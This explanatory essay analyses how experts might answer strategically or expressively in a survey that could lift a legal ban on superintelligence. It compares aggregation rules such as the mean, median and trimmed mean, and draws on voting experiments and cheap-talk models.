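# Strategic and expressive answers in expert surveys that decide whether a superintelligence ban is lifted

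## What would experts be deciding if a superintelligence ban depended on their answers?

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build it, and since 2025 researchers, campaign groups and legislators have called for laws to ban its development. Some want the ban to end once scientists broadly agree that development can go ahead safely. The most direct way to find out whether scientists agree is to survey them. But respondents who know that their answers can end or prolong a ban have a reason to consider that outcome when they answer, and some may misreport their beliefs.

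A prohibition's lifting condition is the rule that determines when the prohibition ends. A survey is consequential if its respondents believe that the result can change a decision.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the best-known conditional proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

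The whole demand is a single sentence, which doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, what share of them would make a consensus broad, how anyone would collect their views, which body would declare that the consensus exists, or what level of risk counts as safe. The institute's own documents also define the technology slightly differently. The preamble to the Statement describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the accompanying press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the bar at "most cognitive tasks". An expert could reasonably give different answers for the two definitions.

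The signatories whom Hardin quotes also read the condition differently. Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a technical result that a survey could report but not produce. The actor Stephen Fry defines superintelligence as a power that people could neither understand nor control, and on that view a consensus that it is safe could never be correct. People with such different expectations can sign the same open wording, but they would have to choose between their readings if the condition for lifting the ban were measurable.

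The idea is popular, at least in the abstract. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents in a US poll, which the institute released alongside the Statement, said nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll deserves some caution because it is an advocacy organisation's own, and respondents can favour "scientific agreement" without having in mind a way to establish it.

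Because the Statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, experts could keep it in place on their own by withholding their consensus, but they would also need public support to end it.

### The bills of 2026

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would turn the call for a prohibition into law. Neither takes over the Statement's first condition.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who heads the group, calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. The bill has 42 clauses and would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, with sentences of up to life imprisonment. It contains no lifting condition, expiry date, survey or expert panel. It uses expert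 judgement only in clause 13, which counts an improvement in a dangerous capability as "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase. The home secretary would also have to review the assessment behind the required precautions at least every six months. Both provisions concern how the state enforces the ban, not whether to lift it.

ControlAI's draft predates the bill's introduction by some months, so details may have changed, but it closely matches the definition and offences that Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* later described. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026, though Mondaq expected the bill to go little further, since private members' bills rarely become law and this one lacked government backing. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more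 than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a flat prohibition and a new federal agency to enforce it. A board of AI experts would give the agency "independent scientific and technical advice" but would have no power to decide anything. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, uses the word "permanently". Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that ending the ban would take a new act of Congress.

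The same bill does set a condition for lifting a different measure, a temporary pause on advanced AI development. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. Officials could meet this administrative condition whatever scientists thought. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, and Sanders intended to revive the legislation when the new Congress convened in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

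The Statement's wording has nonetheless reached Congress. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the consensus condition in the draft findings of another bill, a moratorium on new data centres. But the moratorium itself would end only when Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the legislative text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours a halt, follows a similar pattern. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the Statement, describe how such a prohibition could work, potentially for decades, and place the agreement under an Executive Council of states, with the United States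 and China as its first members.

No law makes the end of a superintelligence ban depend on a survey of experts, and neither bill would, so the case is hypothetical. It would become real if legislators adopted the Statement's first condition and then needed a way to tell when it was met.

### Three ways a survey could serve as the trigger

One option is to set a threshold for the experts' combined estimate of the risk. Each expert states the probability that ending the ban would lead to catastrophe, and the organisers combine the answers with a formula, known as the aggregation rule, and compare the result with the threshold. If the formula is the mean, the size of every answer matters, so an expert who writes 40 percent raises the result much more than one who writes 10. Legislators would have to define catastrophe, choose a time horizon, decide whom to invite and decide how much risk is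 tolerable. The last is likely to be the hardest. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and note that governments routinely act against risks hundreds of times less likely. For anyone who shares that view, even a 5 percent threshold would be too high.

Legislators could instead require a certain share of experts, say three quarters, to agree that development is safe. This is closer to what most people mean by consensus, and it limits the weight of extreme opinions, because a "no" counts once whether the expert fears a 6 percent risk or a 60 percent one. But a yes-or-no answer depends on both how large an expert thinks the risk is and how much risk they consider acceptable. Two experts who both put the risk at 2 percent may honestly give opposite answers. The rule would also have to specify whether experts who decline to answer, or who answer "don't know",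 count against agreement.

The last option is a vote by an appointed panel. A dozen people can study confidential evidence and question one another before they vote, which a mass survey hardly allows. But each vote carries great weight, the members' names are probably public, and whoever appoints the panel has considerable influence over its conclusion. The advisory board in the Sanders and Casar bill would be an obvious candidate if Congress gave it a binding vote.

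### Sincere, strategic and expressive answers

Under any of these rules, experts can give the same answer from different motives. Suppose the survey asks for the probability of catastrophe if the ban ends.

A sincere answer states what the respondent believes. A researcher who thinks the probability is 8 percent writes 8.

A strategic answer is one the respondent chooses for its effect on the decision, whatever she believes. Another researcher also thinks the probability is 8 percent, but she expects the average to fall just short of the threshold, so she answers 40 percent to keep the ban in force.

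An expressive answer is one a respondent gives to show something about himself, such as loyalty, alarm or protest, regardless of its effect. For example, an engineer who thinks the probability is 2 percent might write 50 percent to register his anger at his employer's safety record, even though he doubts his answer will change anything.

A sincere answer can still be inaccurate. Someone whose income depends on AI development may have honestly come to believe that the danger is small. A method that only removes reasons to misreport would not correct that bias.

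The survey's organisers would see an 8, a 40 and a 50, but not the motives behind them. Neither high figure is strange enough to dismiss. Mondaq reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Scher and colleagues cite 20 percent from Bengio and between 10 and 25 percent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, in a statement that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. None of these people was answering a survey that could lift a ban. An expert who gave a similar figure in such a survey might be exaggerating, or might sincerely agree with them.

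Low answers are equally ambiguous. A respondent who writes 0.1 percent may have a well-developed argument that superintelligence would remain controllable, or may hold shares in a company that wants to build it, or both.

Honest experts also differ because they interpret a vague question in different ways. Hubinger's figure refers to everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei's refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". When asked what happens when a ban ends, one expert may picture a cautious public project and another a race between companies. Their numbers could be far apart even if they agreed on every technical point. The overall pattern of answers isn't a reliable guide to motive either. Two tight clusters with nothing in between could come from an organised campaign or from two schools of thought, and a strategic respondent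 who raises her answer from 8 to 12 is very hard to detect.

### What experts stand to gain or lose

An outside interest is whatever a respondent gains or loses from the decision, apart from any payment for answering. Such interests are hard to avoid in this field, and they give some experts a reason to favor keeping the ban and others a reason to favor lifting it.

Money is the most visible stake. The valuations of AI companies depend on expectations of continued breakthroughs, as TechRadar notes, so an employee with equity benefits directly from a low estimate of the risk. Careers are also at stake. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to pursue automated AI research, meaning AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves. The Standard reports that under the American bill, some violators would face up to 20 years in prison and others would be barred from the industry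 for ten years. People who have spent a decade learning to train large models could lose much of the market for their skills. A ban would also create work for others, who would inspect facilities, evaluate models and write the precautionary assessments for as long as it lasted.

Research funding creates a similar divide. A laboratory that gets money from AI companies may do better once the ban ends, while a group that studies how to control superintelligence may find its grants harder to renew after experts declare the problem solved.

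However, an expert's employer is a poor guide to which way the expert will lean. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Miotti describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who said that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People sometimes act against their apparent financial interest, and a rule that excluded company staff from the survey would also exclude staff who do so.

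Public reputation is a less obvious influence on experts' answers. Bengio, Hinton and Russell have signed a call for prohibition, and in a survey under the Statement's terms, scientists like them would judge whether the condition they had demanded was now met. Departing from a published estimate does some harm to an expert's reputation, and so does reversing a public dismissal of the danger.

Fear of catastrophe and hope of benefit are a different kind of interest because they concern everyone's welfare. An expert who considers extinction a real possibility stands to lose everything if the ban ends too early. One who expects superintelligence to bring cures decades sooner may believe that people will die for each further year the ban lasts. Supporters of a ban dispute this. Sobel spoke of AI's "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" when he introduced his bill, but treated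 superintelligence as a separate matter, and several of the Statement's signatories argue that controllable tools can deliver most of the gains. Scher and colleagues do accept that their treaty would forgo some beneficial capabilities. A conflict-of-interest policy can exclude shareholders but can do very little about hope and fear, which may give the most conscientious experts the strongest reasons to answer strategically.

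### An example with 100 experts

A simple case makes these possibilities easier to examine. One hundred experts each state the probability of catastrophe if the ban ends. Sixty of them believe that it is 2 percent and forty believe that it is 8 percent. The aggregation rule is the mean, and the ban ends if the result is below 5 percent. If everyone answers sincerely, the result is

(60 × 2 + 40 × 8) / 100 = 4.4 percent,

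and the ban ends, by a margin of 0.6 percentage points. That margin is small enough for exaggeration to matter.

The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic. They are lower than many of the estimates that prominent researchers have given in public, and real surveys of AI researchers produce far more scattered answers. An expert's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine whether she wants the ban lifted. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent may still favour ending the ban for the sake of medical progress, while someone who puts it at 2 percent may find even that intolerable.

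The choice of trigger can matter as much as the experts' beliefs. Suppose that each expert calls development safe if their own estimate of the risk is under 5 percent. Sixty of the hundred would then call it safe, which would satisfy a simple majority rule but not a two-thirds rule. A minister who picked a panel of nine from the same hundred could give either side a majority. The mean estimate is below the threshold, but forty experts put the risk above it, and few people would call that split a broad scientific consensus.

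## How much can one expert change the result by exaggerating?

If the aggregation rule is the mean, one expert in a hundred can reverse the decision. In the example, sixty experts believe 2 percent and forty believe 8, so sincere answers give a mean of 4.4, just under the threshold of 5. Suppose for simplicity that the sixty want to lift the ban and the forty want to keep it.

### The tug-of-war under the mean

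If one of the forty writes 100 instead of 8, she adds 92 points to a total of 440, the mean rises to 5.32 percent, and the ban stays. She is pivotal, meaning her answer alone changes the decision. An answer of 68 would be enough, because it would bring the mean to exactly 5 percent, which is not below the threshold.

The sixty optimists might anticipate this and all write 0. That takes 120 points off the total and lowers the mean to 4.12 percent, so the ban ends again. But if a second cautious expert then writes 100, the mean rises to 5.04 percent and the ban stays, because the optimists cannot go below 0.

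Experts who overstate the risk can move the mean much further than those who understate it, because all the honest beliefs lie near the bottom of the scale. An expert who believes the risk is 2 percent can understate it by 2 points at most, while one who believes it is 8 percent can overstate it by 92. In a survey of a hundred people, the first can lower the mean by 0.02 points and the second can raise it by 0.92, which is 46 times as much. The two sides would have equal influence if beliefs and the threshold lay near 50 percent, but it is hard to imagine a lifting condition that tolerated such a risk.

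Inviting more experts doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 experts in the same proportions, seven exaggerators could keep the ban if everyone else were sincere. Twenty could keep it even if all 600 optimists wrote 0, which is the same 2 percent of respondents as two in a hundred.

Exaggeration doesn't have to be conspicuous, either. If each of the forty cautious experts wrote 9.5 instead of 8, the mean would be exactly 5 and the ban would stay.

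Once experts expect one another to exaggerate, each has a reason to answer 0 or 100. If all 100 experts do so, the mean is the percentage who wrote 100. A 5 percent threshold on the mean then works as a vote in which more than 95 of the 100 must want the ban lifted, a majority the legislators never chose. The published estimate would also be useless. With forty answers of 100 and sixty of 0, the organisers would announce a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, five times the highest figure anyone in the group believes.

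Publishing the mean gives experts a reason to exaggerate even without a threshold. Suppose the experts don't care about the ban and each only wants the published figure to match their own belief. The sixty will write 0 to pull it down towards 2, and the forty can then write 20 each, which makes the mean 8. No expert can then gain by changing their answer, since the forty have the figure they want and the sixty can't go lower. The public would mistake the minority's view for the average view.

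### Why only limits on the answers stop the escalation

Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, analysed this kind of contest mathematically. In their model each participant holds one piece of the relevant evidence and reports a number, and a central body mechanically averages the reports. Everyone agrees that the result should reflect the combined evidence, but each participant also has a bias, *k*, which the others know. She would like the final figure to be *k* points higher than the evidence supports, or lower if *k* is negative. In a group of *n* people, her best strategy is to overstate her evidence by

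*n* × *k* − (the total overstatement she expects from the others).

The first part is ordinary exaggeration. It grows with the size of the group because she has to add *n* points to her report to move the average of *n* reports by one. The second part, which Rausser and colleagues call counter-exaggeration, is the further distortion she needs to cancel out everyone else's.

The problem arises with just two participants, one who wants the result to be a point too high and one who wants it a point too low. The first overstates by 2. The second then understates by 4, using 2 to cancel the first's exaggeration and 2 to lower the result by a point. The first must now overstate by 6, the second must understate by 8, and so on. They can never settle, because the first needs the two distortions to add up to +2 and the second needs them to add up to −2.

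Rausser and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of participants with different biases. If people may report any number, there is no equilibrium in definite strategies, since someone will always want to change theirs. Limiting the permitted reports ends the escalation, but all participants except at most one will sometimes want to go beyond the limit and have to stop there.

A survey about probabilities already limits answers to between 0 and 100 percent. In a large survey, an expert who exaggerates to move the average reaches those limits almost immediately. By the formula, one expert in a survey of 100 who wants to raise the average by one point should overstate by 100 points, the full length of the scale.

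The limits also destroy information. Everyone whose preferred report would exceed the maximum reports the maximum, so a person with mildly worrying evidence and a person with alarming evidence give the same answer and can't be told apart later. In the model, this bunching is the only source of loss. Participants know one another's biases and can correct for them, so misreporting does no harm until someone hits a limit. The organisers of a survey on superintelligence would lose more information because they wouldn't know each expert's bias and couldn't correct for it.

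One version of the model fits small risks especially well. It sets a lower limit on reports and an upper limit so high that nobody reaches it. The participant with the largest upward bias then gets, on average, exactly the result she wants, and everyone else understates, including people who want nearly the same result. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can't exceed 100 percent, but people who believe it is 2 or 8 percent are far from that limit and close to the lower limit of zero.

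Lowering the ceiling on answers would reduce how much one expert could change the result. If the survey accepted no answer above 10 percent, thirty of the forty cautious experts, rather than one, would have to exaggerate to keep the ban when the optimists answered sincerely. If everyone went to the extremes under that ceiling, the rule would amount to a simple majority vote. But an expert whose sincere estimate is 20 percent, as Bengio's reportedly is, could no longer report it. Rausser and colleagues find that limits narrower than the range of the evidence make the average less informative. In their main case, wider limits don't help either, because biased participants stretch their reports by the same amount. Their conclusions concern decisions that vary by degrees, such as how much to invest in a project, where every point of the average matters to every participant. A ban either ends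 or stays, so experts have even less reason to stop short of the limit.

One argument against excluding biased experts is that, in the model, a participant who answers strategically still improves the result if she has evidence that nobody else has. Her answer reflects some of that evidence even though she distorts it. Company researchers who have seen unpublished safety tests would be an obvious example.

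### What the median protects and what it doesn't

Using the median, the middle answer when all answers are in order, removes most of the influence of extreme answers. In the example, the median is 2 percent, and it stays there even if all forty cautious experts write 100, because the middle answer still comes from the other sixty.

The economist Hervé Moulin published the classic result on this subject in 1980. It assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has an ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. If the number of people is odd and the group adopts the median of their reported ideals, the rule is strategy-proof: a sincere report serves each person at least as well as any other, whatever the rest do, so nobody has to guess how others will answer.

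Suppose an expert wants the published figure to be 8 and the median is 3. Her sincere answer is already above the median, so raising it to 100 leaves the median at 3. She could move the median only by dropping her answer below 3, which would push it further from 8. If the median is already 8, she has no reason to exaggerate. With an even number of answers, the median is usually the average of the middle two, and the people who gave those answers can shift it somewhat by exaggerating, so an odd number of respondents is safer.

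Moulin's result assumes that people care about the number itself. Under a lifting condition, most of them will care about the number only because it decides whether the ban is lifted. If that happens when the median is below 5 percent, an expert who wants to keep the ban is equally happy with a median of 5, 8 or 60 percent. Any answer of 5 or more serves her equally well, and any answer below 5 serves an opponent of the ban. She has no reason to exaggerate or to be accurate, so her answer shows only which decision she wants.

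The decision an expert wants may not match her belief about the risk. With the law's threshold at 5 percent, an expert who believes the risk is 8 percent but still wants the ban lifted does better to write 4. One who believes it is 2 percent but finds even that intolerable does better to write 6. An expert loses nothing by answering sincerely only when her belief falls on the same side of the threshold as the decision she wants. This is always so if the most risk she would accept is exactly 5 percent. Otherwise, it depends on whether her belief lies between her own limit and the legal one.

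With a threshold, using the median amounts to a majority vote among experts on whether the ban should end. That may be a reasonable way to decide, but the organisers shouldn't describe the result as an estimate of risk. Legislators who want more than a simple majority could, for example, require the 75th percentile, the value that three quarters of the answers do not exceed, to be below 5 percent. In the example the 75th percentile is 8 percent, so the ban would stay. This rule gives the same protection against exaggeration, because it still uses only the order of the answers, but it has the same weakness, because it is equivalent to asking whether three quarters of experts consider development safe enough.

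All of this assumes that experts want different outcomes. Experts who want the same outcome but have different evidence can have other reasons to answer insincerely.

### Trimmed means and the geometric mean of odds

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The organisers discard a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and average the rest. Figure skating has used this method to combine judges' scores, and LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, has used it to combine banks' own estimates.

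If the organisers of the expert survey drop the ten highest and the ten lowest answers, sincere answers give a trimmed mean of 4.25 percent. Up to ten answers of 100 have no effect, because the organisers drop them all. An eleventh counts in full, which raises the trimmed mean to 5.4 percent and keeps the ban. Trimming therefore stops a lone exaggerator from changing the result, but a group slightly larger than the number of answers dropped from each end can still change it. Its members don't have to conspire, since each loses nothing by exaggerating, even if the organisers discard the answer.

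To find the geometric mean of odds, the organisers multiply the odds from all hundred experts, take the hundredth root and convert the result back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 2 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 49 and 8 percent to odds of 1 to 11.5. The effect of changing one answer depends on the ratio between its new and old odds. Lowering an answer from 2 percent to 0.2 percent therefore has about as large an effect on the combined odds as raising it from 2 percent to 17 percent, whereas with the ordinary mean the effect of lowering it is trivial by comparison.

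In the example, sincere answers give 3.5 percent, which is further below the threshold than the 4.4 percent given by the mean. The optimists also have more room to respond. However, a single answer of 100 percent has infinite odds and makes the result 100 percent on its own, a single 0 makes it 0, and one of each leaves it undefined. The organisers would therefore have to limit answers to a range such as 0.1 to 99.9 percent. Without such limits, an optimist could always add another zero after the decimal point, and the endless escalation that Rausser and colleagues describe would return.

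The rules compare as follows in the example, where an exaggerator who wants to keep the ban gives the highest permitted answer and an optimist who exaggerates gives the lowest.

| Aggregation rule | Result if all are sincere | Exaggerators needed to keep the ban if the rest are sincere | Exaggerators needed if all 60 optimists write the lowest answer | Experts who must want the ban lifted if all 100 give extreme answers |
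|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.4% | 1 | 2 | 96 |
| Trimmed mean, 10 dropped at each end | 4.25% | 11 | 12 | 87 |
| Trimmed mean, 25 dropped at each end | 3.8% | 26 | 27 | 73 |
| Geometric mean of odds, answers from 0.1% to 99.9% | 3.5% | 4 | 24 | 72 |
| Median | 2% | 40 are not enough | 40 are not enough | 51 |

The last column shows the voting rule that each formula amounts to when everyone exaggerates. For the geometric mean of odds, this rule depends on the range of allowed answers, a technical choice that few legislators would notice. If the organisers allowed answers from 0.01 to 99.99 percent, the required number would fall from 72 to 66.

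Theory gives little reason to expect moderate trimming to make people more honest. In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) studied people with single-peaked preferences who each submit a number to a trimmed mean. They looked for outcomes in which no person or group could do better by changing their answers. At every level of trimming short of taking the median, everyone except possibly one person answers at one end of the scale or the other. The amount of trimming still affects the resulting mean.

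Louis and colleagues also show that when people answer strategically, less trimming brings the result closer to the midpoint of the scale, and more trimming brings it closer to what the median person wants. If experts put the risk at a few percent, the midpoint of 50 percent is far above what any of them believes. An untrimmed mean therefore pulls the result upwards and favours keeping the ban. Louis and colleagues quote Francis Galton's 1907 objection that averaging assigns "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

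### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can show whether people exaggerate, because the experimenter assigns each participant an ideal outcome and so knows what a sincere answer would be. In an early test, Marchese and Montefiori (2011), *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, participants voted on the quantity of a public good and the group adopted the mean. Theories disagreed about how much people would distort their votes. Some later economists cite the experiment as evidence that people vote for extremes, while others describe only modest misrepresentation, with group results between the sincere and the fully strategic outcome.

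Louis and colleagues tested their theory on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. The students played up to 80 rounds in groups of five, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each round. Every student had a personal target between 1 and 100 and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. The result was the mean of the group's votes for one third of the students, the median for another third, and a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest votes for the rest. The students could see one another's targets and votes on the screen and had at least 20 seconds to respond.

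Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes lay at one end of the scale. Votes were on average 20.3 points away from the voter's target under the mean, 19.5 points under the trimmed mean and 12.5 points under the median. The difference between the mean and the trimmed mean was not statistically significant. Trimming hardly reduced misreporting overall, even though it dropped two votes out of five, more than most organisers would consider. Students with the most extreme targets did exaggerate a little less when votes were trimmed.

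The students were not perfectly strategic, however. A sizeable minority of their votes were away from the extremes, more than the theory predicted. Louis and colleagues estimated that group results under the two means behaved like a blend, with a weight of 77 percent on the fully strategic outcome and 23 percent on the sincere one. They didn't count how many students voted sincerely.

Under the median, students whose target was in the middle of their group voted on average only 2.8 points away from it, and their votes determined the result. Those with the most extreme targets voted 18.6 points away from theirs, about as far as under the mean. Their votes were unlikely to affect the result, so they lost nothing by choosing almost any number on their side of the median. The group result was therefore close to what Moulin's theory predicts, although many individual votes were not sincere. Organisers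 who use the median for the decision could mislead readers if they then publish the full spread of answers as a picture of expert opinion.

A second laboratory test measured how often whole groups ended up with the sincere result. For *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) recruited 120 participants in Karlsruhe. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects, using either the mean or a median adjusted so that the shares added up to 100. Each participant had an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's division came to it. Participants knew one another's ideals in only some rounds. The experiment produced 2,880 individual decisions and 576 group results, half under each rule.

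None of the 288 group results under the mean matched the result of sincere voting, compared with 39 of 288 (about 14 percent) under the adjusted median. Some individuals may still have voted sincerely under the mean, since one exaggerator is enough to shift a group's result, but no group of five was entirely sincere when its members could gain by exaggerating. Fully strategic play was also rare under the mean, where only 8 of the 288 results matched the main strategic equilibrium that the researchers had calculated.

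Puppe and Rollmann found that under the mean, participants cast the predicted extreme votes more often when the best strategy was obvious than when they had to work it out. Under the adjusted median, one participant in some groups could have gotten exactly the division she wanted by misreporting, but the calculation was difficult and nobody managed it. A complicated formula might therefore discourage some manipulation in an expert survey, but it would be a weak safeguard against mathematically trained respondents. Under the mean, respondents would hardly need to calculate anything, because anyone who wants to keep the ban can see that a higher number helps.

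*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) gives more encouraging evidence from outside the laboratory, concluding that strategic behaviour was much less common than laboratory results would suggest. Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 Karlsruhe students by email, in 30 groups of 17, to help allocate real donations. Each group divided €100 between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean and half used the median. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how many people voted.

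Only 12 percent of the students voting under the mean rule and 18 percent of those voting under the median rule correctly identified how much their vote had changed the result, and very few underestimated it. If experts also overestimate their influence, some may think a strategic answer is worth giving when their actual influence is too small to justify it.

There are good reasons to expect less restraint in a survey that could lift a ban on superintelligence. The students were choosing between two harmless projects, were not paid according to the result, and didn't know what the other voters wanted. AI experts would have careers and money at stake, many would believe that lives depended on the answer, and they would have a fair idea of how the others would vote from their colleagues' public statements. The laboratory encouraged more exaggeration than such a survey would, because its participants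 played repeatedly for payment and in some rounds saw exactly what they were up against. The true rate of exaggeration among experts probably lies somewhere between the two settings, but the exact rate matters less for the mean than it might seem, because in the example one insincere expert among the cautious forty is enough to keep the ban even if the other 99 experts are sincere.

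## Would experts who all want a safe decision answer truthfully?

Experts who want opposite decisions have a reason to exaggerate. But even if all experts want the ban to end if development would be safe and to stay if it wouldn't, some may answer insincerely. They may want slightly more caution than the law requires, or they may try to allow for how everyone else will answer.

### How a small difference in goals spoils precise advice

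Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard analysis of advice that the listener can't check. In their model, an adviser learns something relevant to a decision and sends a message about it to the decision-maker, who then acts. Economists call this cheap talk because the adviser can send any message without direct penalty and nobody can verify it.

In the simplest case, the adviser learns a number *t* that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It could stand for how much testing superintelligence needs before anyone may develop it. The decision-maker chooses a level *y* and wants it to equal *t*. The adviser agrees that greater danger calls for more testing, but she always wants a little more of it than he does. Her ideal level is *t* + *b*, where *b* is her bias, and he knows what it is. Each of them loses the square of the distance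 between the chosen level and their own ideal:

decision-maker's loss = (*y* − *t*)²

adviser's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

If the adviser's bias were 0.05 and the decision-maker took her at her word, she would report 0.35 whenever the truth was 0.30. Once he learned to subtract 0.05, she would add 0.10, and her exact figures would soon be meaningless. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares such an adviser to a presidential adviser who favours military intervention and so describes every conflict as very serious.

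Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only whether the number is below or above 0.40. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.20 after "low" and 0.70 after "high". If the truth is 0.30, the adviser would like 0.35, but she can no longer raise the decision by just 0.05. Saying "high" would raise it by 0.50, which is much too far, so she says "low". At exactly 0.40, her ideal is 0.45, halfway between the two possible decisions, so she is indifferent.

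Three messages also work, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 0.20, four times the bias, for the adviser to be indifferent at each boundary. Four ranges would therefore need a scale longer than 0 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.20, but the scale's length is 1. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three distinguishable messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser's messages convey no information.

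With three messages, the decision typically misses the decision-maker's ideal by about 0.13, more than twice the bias that causes the loss of precision. This hurts the adviser too. She would do better if she could commit to reporting the exact truth, but the decision-maker has no reason to believe such a promise.

A lifting condition differs from this model in two ways. The model's decision-maker can allow for the adviser's bias, whereas a law would apply a fixed formula to the answers. A ban also either ends or stays, so the decision doesn't require precise advice. Under a median rule, for example, an expert has a reason to mislead only when her estimate lies between her own limit and the legal one. Small differences in caution would therefore do less harm to the decision than to the published estimates.

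People also tend to be more honest than the model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, a laboratory test, confirmed that advisers reveal less when their interests diverge from the decision-maker's, but their messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows. A dislike of lying may be one reason. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews several models that include honest advisers or a penalty for lying. In one of them, even a very small penalty favours the most informative outcome possible in Crawford and Sobel's theory.

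### Why truthful answers are harder to sustain in a large poll

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) extended the analysis from one adviser to many. In its model, a policymaker polls people who differ in both information and ideology, then sets a policy. According to *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008), each respondent privately receives one of two signals about the facts and gives one of two answers. Everyone wants the policy to fit the facts, but some would always set it higher than the policymaker would, and others lower.

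If a poll is small and the respondents' ideologies are similar, truthful answers by everyone are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own answer. Each answer moves the policy a long way, so a respondent who lies may push it past her own ideal. Truthful answers are not an equilibrium in a large poll, because each answer moves the policy too little for a lie to push it past the respondent's ideal.

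A simple example shows how quickly adding respondents creates a reason to lie. Suppose the policymaker initially considers every level between 0 and 1 equally likely, and each respondent's signal is "high" with a probability equal to the true level. If *n* people answer truthfully, changing one answer from "low" to "high" raises the policymaker's best estimate by 1/(*n* + 2). A respondent who wants the policy to be 0.05 higher than the facts warrant gains from a false "high" only if it raises the estimate by less than 0.10, twice her bias. With eight respondents, the rise is exactly 0.10, so she gains nothing by lying. With nine, it is about 0.09, and she does better to lie. With 98, it is 0.01, and even someone with a bias of 0.006 has a reason to lie.

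Burke and Taylor's *What's in a poll?* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion about pre-election polls, where respondents want to influence how other people vote. Truthful answers can be an equilibrium in a small electorate if voting takes almost no time or effort, but not in a large one. Small expert panels have an advantage in this respect.

A large poll can still be informative. In Morgan and Stocken's model, centrists answer truthfully, while extremists give the answer that suits their ideology, whatever their private information. As the poll grows, the share of centrists shrinks towards zero, but their number keeps rising, so the policymaker can eventually learn the truth. This happens only if enough respondents lean each way. If the policymaker's ideology is far from everyone else's, the poll can't reveal all the information, however large it is. A survey of AI experts might be too small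 for this even if these conditions hold, because the number of qualified people is limited.

Morgan and Stocken also show that ordinary polling statistics are biased and misstate the margin of error when some answers are strategic, and they construct estimators to correct for this. As a simplified example, suppose 100 experts answer "safe" or "dangerous". Thirty always say "dangerous", ten always say "safe", and the other sixty report their signals truthfully. If half of those sixty have a "dangerous" signal, 60 percent of the experts say "dangerous". An analyst who knows the make-up of the group can subtract the thirty automatic answers and divide the remaining thirty by sixty, which gives the correct 50 percent. The 95 percent margin of error widens from about 10 percentage points to 13, because only sixty answers carry information.

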